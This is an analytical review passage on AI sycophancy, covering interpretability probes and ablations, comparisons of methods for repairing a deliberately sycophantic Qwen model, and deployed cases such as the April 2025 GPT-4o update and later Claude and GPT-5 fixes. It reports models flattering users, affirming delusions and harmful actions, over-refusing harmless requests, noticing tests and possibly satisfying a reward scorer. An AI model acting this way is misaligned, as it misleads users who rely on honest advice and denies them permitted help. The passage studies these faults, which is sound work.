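Pandey found the sycophancy direction by contrasting prompts where the user was wrong with prompts where the user was right, regardless of the model's answer. The direction should therefore mainly indicate that a claim is false, and a good model needs that information to correct the user. This interpretation fits the measurements at least as well as Pandey's conclusion that alignment training "masks but does not remove" the circuit behind sycophancy.

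Several interventions fit this interpretation. When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain true-or-false questions stayed at about 70%. Ablating the direction in Gemma-2-27B raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%. If these parts had mainly caused the models to agree, removing them should have reduced sycophancy.

The larger ablation effect in Llama-3.3 then means the refreshed model relies more on detecting the error, which is a welcome change. Adding the 27 points to its normal rate gives about 30% sycophancy without the direction, still below the older model's 39% with the direction intact. So the refresh must have also changed something else, which these measurements don't identify.

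In two models, however, the shared parts seem to contribute to agreement as well as to detecting errors. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong claim, and silencing its shared heads reduced this agreement by 61 points. In Mistral-7B, ablating the direction for false statements reduced sycophancy by 14% before the targeted training and by 22% after it. Ma and colleagues found that yielding to pressure and accepting evidence share many components, which also suggests that a clean separation is unlikely.

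The number of heads shared by the two rankings is a poor guide to how a model will behave. Sycophancy fell to less than a tenth in Llama and more than tripled in Zephyr, while the overlap hardly changed in either. Even a small Qwen model with no chat training had 7 of the top 15 heads in common between the two rankings. The overlap seems to come from pretraining and to survive post-training of any kind. Each Llama count compares two rankings within one model, so the counts don't show how many of the 51 shared heads in the new model were among the 57 in the old one.

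Pandey's claim that models detect the error and override it is better supported for small models than for large ones. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the separation between cases where the model resisted and cases where it gave in was stronger in the middle layers than in the final layer, as one would expect if later layers overrode the earlier detection of the error. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such decline. Replacing the outputs of its 57 shared heads with their averages also had no clear effect on sycophancy, perhaps because a large model has many parallel routes to the same answer.

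### Looking for the tendency to give in

To test whether the tendency to agree remains inside the model after training, researchers need a direction that separates giving in from holding firm when the user's claim is wrong in both cases. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closer to this. It contrasts replies such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" with replies that disagree and keep the original answer. A direction computed this way from a model after SFT alone could steer it towards giving in, and worked better than the direction Blank and colleagues had computed from the versions before and after DPO. So the model already had a usable direction for giving in before the preference stage.

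*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes another study that found directions for character traits, including sycophancy, early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 and another open model. Those early directions still steered the models after post-training. This is better evidence for persistence than the shared heads are, because the directions affect sycophancy itself, but it shows only that researchers can make a trained model sycophantic by intervening. A model presumably needs some representation of flattery to write dialogue for a flatterer in a play, even if it never flatters its users.

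*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other forms of untruth. The paper tests whether probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood can detect sycophantic lying. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The paper's conclusion seems to conflict with Pandey's stable probes.

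Pandey proposes that ordinary probes pick up details specific to one task, while a simple average difference captures what the tasks share. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes that transferred at 0.83 to 0.85 in Pandey's own tests were ordinary logistic regressions on the full activations. The two studies may have measured different things. Pandey's probe detected whether the user was wrong, which is close to whether a statement is false, while sycophantic lying also depends on what the model does about the error. Post-training could reorganise how the model represents sycophantic lying without changing how it represents the user's error.

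### One faulty model, several repairs

Training methods that target the same fault can change a model's internals differently. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared several methods on Gemma 3 4B. Three methods that trained internal activations moved the model's states in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79 at one middle layer. Another method shared no direction with them.

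The widest comparison of methods comes from a series of blog posts by one person learning the techniques, so the results are only suggestive. The first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, describes how the author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering or falsely agreeing answers. Later posts repair that model in several ways and measure it with the same tests. The training methods differ as follows:

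- DPO, as described earlier, uses the sycophantic model as its reference.
- SimPO uses preference pairs but has no reference model. It compares the average log probability per token of the two responses.
- IPO has a reference model, but its loss is the squared distance between the gap $h_w-h_l$ and a target of $1/(2\beta)$, so it also penalises overshooting.
- GRPO uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, scored by a reward model fitted to the same pairs.
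- The constitution-based versions use answers that a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote under seven rules against sycophancy. One version imitates the rewritten answers. The other uses DPO to prefer them to the sycophantic originals.

In the table, sycophancy is a combined score from over 20,000 answers, and accuracy is measured on questions without pressure. The last three columns show how well a probe trained on the sycophantic model worked on each of the other models. The author repeated the measurement several times, most recently with a retrained sycophantic model.

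| Model | Sycophancy | Accuracy | Old probe, early posts | Old probe, joint rerun | Old probe, last post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 61.6% | 0.611 | – | 0.661 |
| Made sycophantic | 0.467 | 48.5% | – | – | – |
| DPO | 0.268 | 57.7% | 0.677 | 0.784 | – |
| SimPO | 0.176 | 55.8% | 0.503 | 0.676 | – |
| IPO | 0.281 | 46.6% | 0.365 | 0.538 | – |
| GRPO | 0.169 | 53.1% | – | 0.665 | 0.651 |
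| Constitution, imitation | 0.348 | – | – | – | 0.738 |
| Constitution, DPO | 0.166 | – | – | – | 0.701 |

The probe scores vary between runs. *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* bases its title partly on SimPO's score of 0.503, which is about what guessing would give. In the joint rerun described in *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, SimPO scored 0.676, a change larger than most of the differences between methods. The original model, which had no sycophancy training, scored 0.661 in the last run, so a score near that level is no evidence that any effect of that training survives.

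IPO had the lowest probe scores in both runs that included it, which suggests that it changed the model's internals most. It also had the lowest accuracy the posts report for any repaired model, and it was slightly more sycophantic than the DPO version. *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* suggests that IPO's loss kept changing the model after the behaviour had improved, and damaged its factual knowledge. IPO also uses a reference model, so its result counts against the idea that a reference model alone keeps changes shallow.

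In contrast, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* reports that the old probe still worked better on the least sycophantic model, trained with constitution-based DPO, than on the original. A new probe predicted when the constitution-based model would give in, with an AUROC of up to 0.877, compared with 0.853 for the deliberately sycophantic model. The post attributes this to a sharper internal distinction between honesty and sycophancy. A simpler possibility is that the constitution-based model gives in mainly when it is uncertain of the answer, and the probe detects that uncertainty.

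Both constitution-based versions in *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried* were targeted fixes, since all seven rules concerned sycophancy. They used the same rewritten answers, but imitation left sycophancy at 0.348, while DPO reduced it to 0.166. The training method can therefore matter as much as the principle behind the data.

### Whether persistence predicts relapse

An internal trace would matter most to a developer if it predicted that the fault would return. The Qwen series reports one direct test of this. After the sycophantic model was repaired with DPO, both it and the original Qwen3-8B were trained on the flattering answers again, with identical settings. A user's wrong suggestion then increased the repaired model's sycophancy by 0.280 after 5 training steps, compared with only 0.255 for the original model after 50.

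That is a clear difference, but *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* used the same flattering answers for both rounds of training. The repaired model may have relearned quickly because its weights still held traces of those particular answers, rather than a general tendency to flatter. Using new examples of sycophancy on different subjects in the second round would have distinguished between these explanations. The test also used a fault recently trained into the model, so a fault from pretraining or ordinary preference data might behave differently.

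In this model, the trace that the probe detected did not stop the repair from transferring to new kinds of prompts. Sycophancy training had raised the rate at which the model praised bad arguments from 3% to 39%. The repair lowered it to 4%, even though the DPO pairs covered only factual questions. Sycophantic feedback overall fell slightly below its original level. The repair was weakest on prompts close to its training data, where the model still accepted more wrong suggestions than the original had (44.7% compared with 39.3%).

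No study has yet shown that repaired models relapse sooner when they retain a stronger internal trace of the old behavior. The Qwen series reports the relearning test only for DPO, so its probe scores for the other methods cannot be compared with relearning results. Pandey suggests that leaving the circuit intact could make a repair fragile, but tested only single-turn conversations and did not retrain the repaired models. Other evidence on relapse lacks internal measurements. For example, training on school mathematics undid much of the refusal training in one earlier experiment, while the effects of Anthropic's constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

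Until someone connects the two kinds of evidence, a relearning test is more useful to a developer than a probe. Five training steps on a small model take very little compute. If a repaired model becomes sycophantic again after a few steps on the kind of data customers will use for fine-tuning, the developer has reason to distrust the repair, regardless of the internal measurements.

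## What deployed models show

Deployment exposes faults that no experiment would have looked for, because hundreds of millions of people use a chat model for their own purposes. But it is hard to determine from deployment why a fault appeared or went away, because each release combines changes to data, rewards and product features, and companies publish only some of those changes.

### A general update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

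The best-documented case is a broad update that introduced a specific fault. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each update involved new post-training, with separate rewards for correctness, safety, user approval and other qualities. Such an update is an alignment refresh, or close to one.

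The April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

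OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two posts on the episode, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second post described an update that combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

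Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary reward makes up a share $p$ of the total, the honest reply scores $0.4+0.4p$ and the flattering one $0.9-0.4p$, so training favours honesty only when $p$ is above 62.5%. If the primary reward starts at 100%, a change that takes 15 percentage points from it leaves its share at 85% and would pass a test on its own. Three such changes together lower the share to 55%, and training starts to favour flattery.

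OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the favourable user data.

The user trials were unlikely to catch this fault because they relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to cause it. Experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, suggest that side-by-side preferences would have been no better at catching it. Their 2,405 participants rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again.

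OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good, and give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to change its training and system prompts to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy, and to base rewards more on long-term satisfaction.

The episode fits the theory that preference training amplifies any bias towards agreement in the reward. It is weaker evidence than an ablation, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish runs that tested each change separately. Refreshes also don't always have this effect, since Meta's refresh of Llama 3.1 coincided with a large fall in sycophancy.

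### Training GPT-5 against sycophancy

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations resembling real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the new chat model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

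The live result is more convincing because the messages came from users rather than a test set. It was also about as large as the offline improvement of 64%, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But GPT-5 differed from earlier models in many other ways, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the sycophancy reward. It also didn't say whether the tests used the same scoring method as training. If they did, the model may partly have learned to satisfy that method.

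The same system card reports that the chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and somewhat worse at following the company's instructions over a user's. There is no particular reason to connect these declines with the sycophancy training.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. Surge AI, a data company, describes a backlash from users who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 "stiff and robotic". Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer soon complained that "Great question!" had started to appear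 in replies where it hadn't before.

These complaints can't establish that training against sycophancy made GPT-5 cold, because everything about the model was new and people had lost one they were used to. Warmth and sycophancy can also occur separately. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both whether a reply took the user's side and whether its tone was warm or neutral. Taking the user's side made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, while tone had no significant effect on either. Some friendly phrases are still empty praise, such as telling every user that they have asked a good question. But a developer could restore a friendly tone without restoring the more harmful tendency to take the user's side, provided it measured the two separately.

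### The October 2025 update for users in distress

OpenAI next made a targeted repair to how ChatGPT handles conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Only some of the behavior it targeted, such as affirming a user's delusions, is sycophancy. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers and advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad conduct and used them to train and evaluate the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that undesirable responses became 65–80% less common.

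OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with the updated one of 3 October. The table shows some of its results. The first eight rows show the share of replies in deliberately difficult conversations that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (targeted) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions (targeted) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
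| Self-harm, intent (targeted) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions (targeted) | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Factual accuracy (SimpleQA) | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hallucination rate (SimpleQA, lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Scores improved in eight of the nine policy categories outside the target areas and on all four jailbreak tests. These gains could be a side effect of the targeted training or the result of other changes in the same update. The model may also simply have become more cautious, and the addendum has no test of over-refusal that could rule this out. The small losses on factual questions are close to what chance could produce on a test of about 4,000 questions.

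The two largest gains probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail 30% of the time, but on unrelated conversations. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, that model fails every time and the newer one fails 30% of the time, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model passed some of the cases.

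Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o on difficult conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which use a different baseline, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Still, their ratings are a partial check on whether the model has merely learned OpenAI's guides.

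Estimates from real use can also reflect changes other than training. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, announced tests of a system that switches to another model when a conversation becomes sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI credits the 65% fall in undesirable responses about self-harm to the improved model and additional safeguards together, so the figure can't be used to estimate the effect of training.

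For a later feature that gives ChatGPT safety summaries, OpenAI did check everyday conversations. It found that replies were broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference. This is the right kind of check, although user preference was the measure that failed in April 2025.

### Relationship advice from Claude

Anthropic has published the clearest account of a targeted sycophancy fix in a released model. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used automated tools to study a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationship questions were much more common than spirituality questions and accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic chose them as the target.

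The researchers looked at how users pushed back in these conversations, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They built synthetic relationship scenarios from these patterns. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them by how well they followed its constitution, a general standard that isn't specific to relationships.

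To test the result, Anthropic gave new models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and presented the earlier replies as the new model's own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it also improved across guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back, while Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout.

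If the relationship data caused the wider improvement, this would be a good example of transfer from narrow prompts. Anthropic says it can't establish this because it has no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new data. Choosing conversations that earlier models had handled badly may again favour the new model. The graders were also Claude models, so they would miss any blind spot they share with the model they grade.

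### System cards from 2026

Later reports show more of the side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, describes sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. But "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common, as one would expect from pushing a model away from flattery. The card's section on training mentions only general post-training towards the values in Claude's constitution, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 received targeted data like the relationship scenarios. Sonnet 5 also remarked more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, though Anthropic found only modest effects on its behaviour.

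Over-refusal varied among the 2026 Claude models. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results look like shifts in the threshold for refusing, in roughly opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 seems to have avoided the trade-off, since Anthropic found that it kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

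Developers also correct some faults without retraining. Claude Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless requests but responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic corrected most of these problems by updating the system prompt on its website. Such a change is quick to make and easy to undo, but it doesn't apply to customers who use the model with their own instructions. OpenAI used the same method as a stopgap in April 2025 and considers system prompts less effective than post-training.

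These cards would be more useful for comparing targeted and broad training if they explained which tests resembled the training data. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discusses how its alignment evaluations relate to training, what they indicate about generalisation, and how the model's awareness of being tested limits that evidence.

### Measurements by outsiders

The largest independent study of sycophancy in advice, by Cheng and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They tested eleven models: four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, and seven open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) submitted a preprint with the same title on 1 October 2025, so the original tests were done before then. The results describe an earlier generation of models and can't show whether the repairs in Opus 4.7 or Sonnet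 5 worked.

The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On general requests for advice, this difference is in percentage points and averaged 48, with people endorsing the user's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%. According to The Decoder, the gap for individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions that users described.

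As in the PlurPO experiments, these rates cover only replies with an explicit stance. On the general advice questions, a typical model took such a stance in 885 of 3,027 replies, or 29%. Explicit endorsements therefore made up about a quarter of all its replies, and any other approval was less direct.

The difference in definitions also explains why Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations while the models in this study endorsed users 87% of the time. Anthropic's figure covers all such conversations and counts only agreement or praise that its classifier labeled excessive. The 87% figure excludes replies without a clear stance and includes approval of sensible plans, so it is informative mainly in comparison with the human rate.

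All eleven models were products or finished open releases, and their makers had presumably given them broad alignment training of some kind. Even so, none came close to the human rate on general advice. Outsiders could now test whether targeted training brings models close to that rate by putting the same questions to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and counting the replies that avoid taking a stance as well as those that approve.
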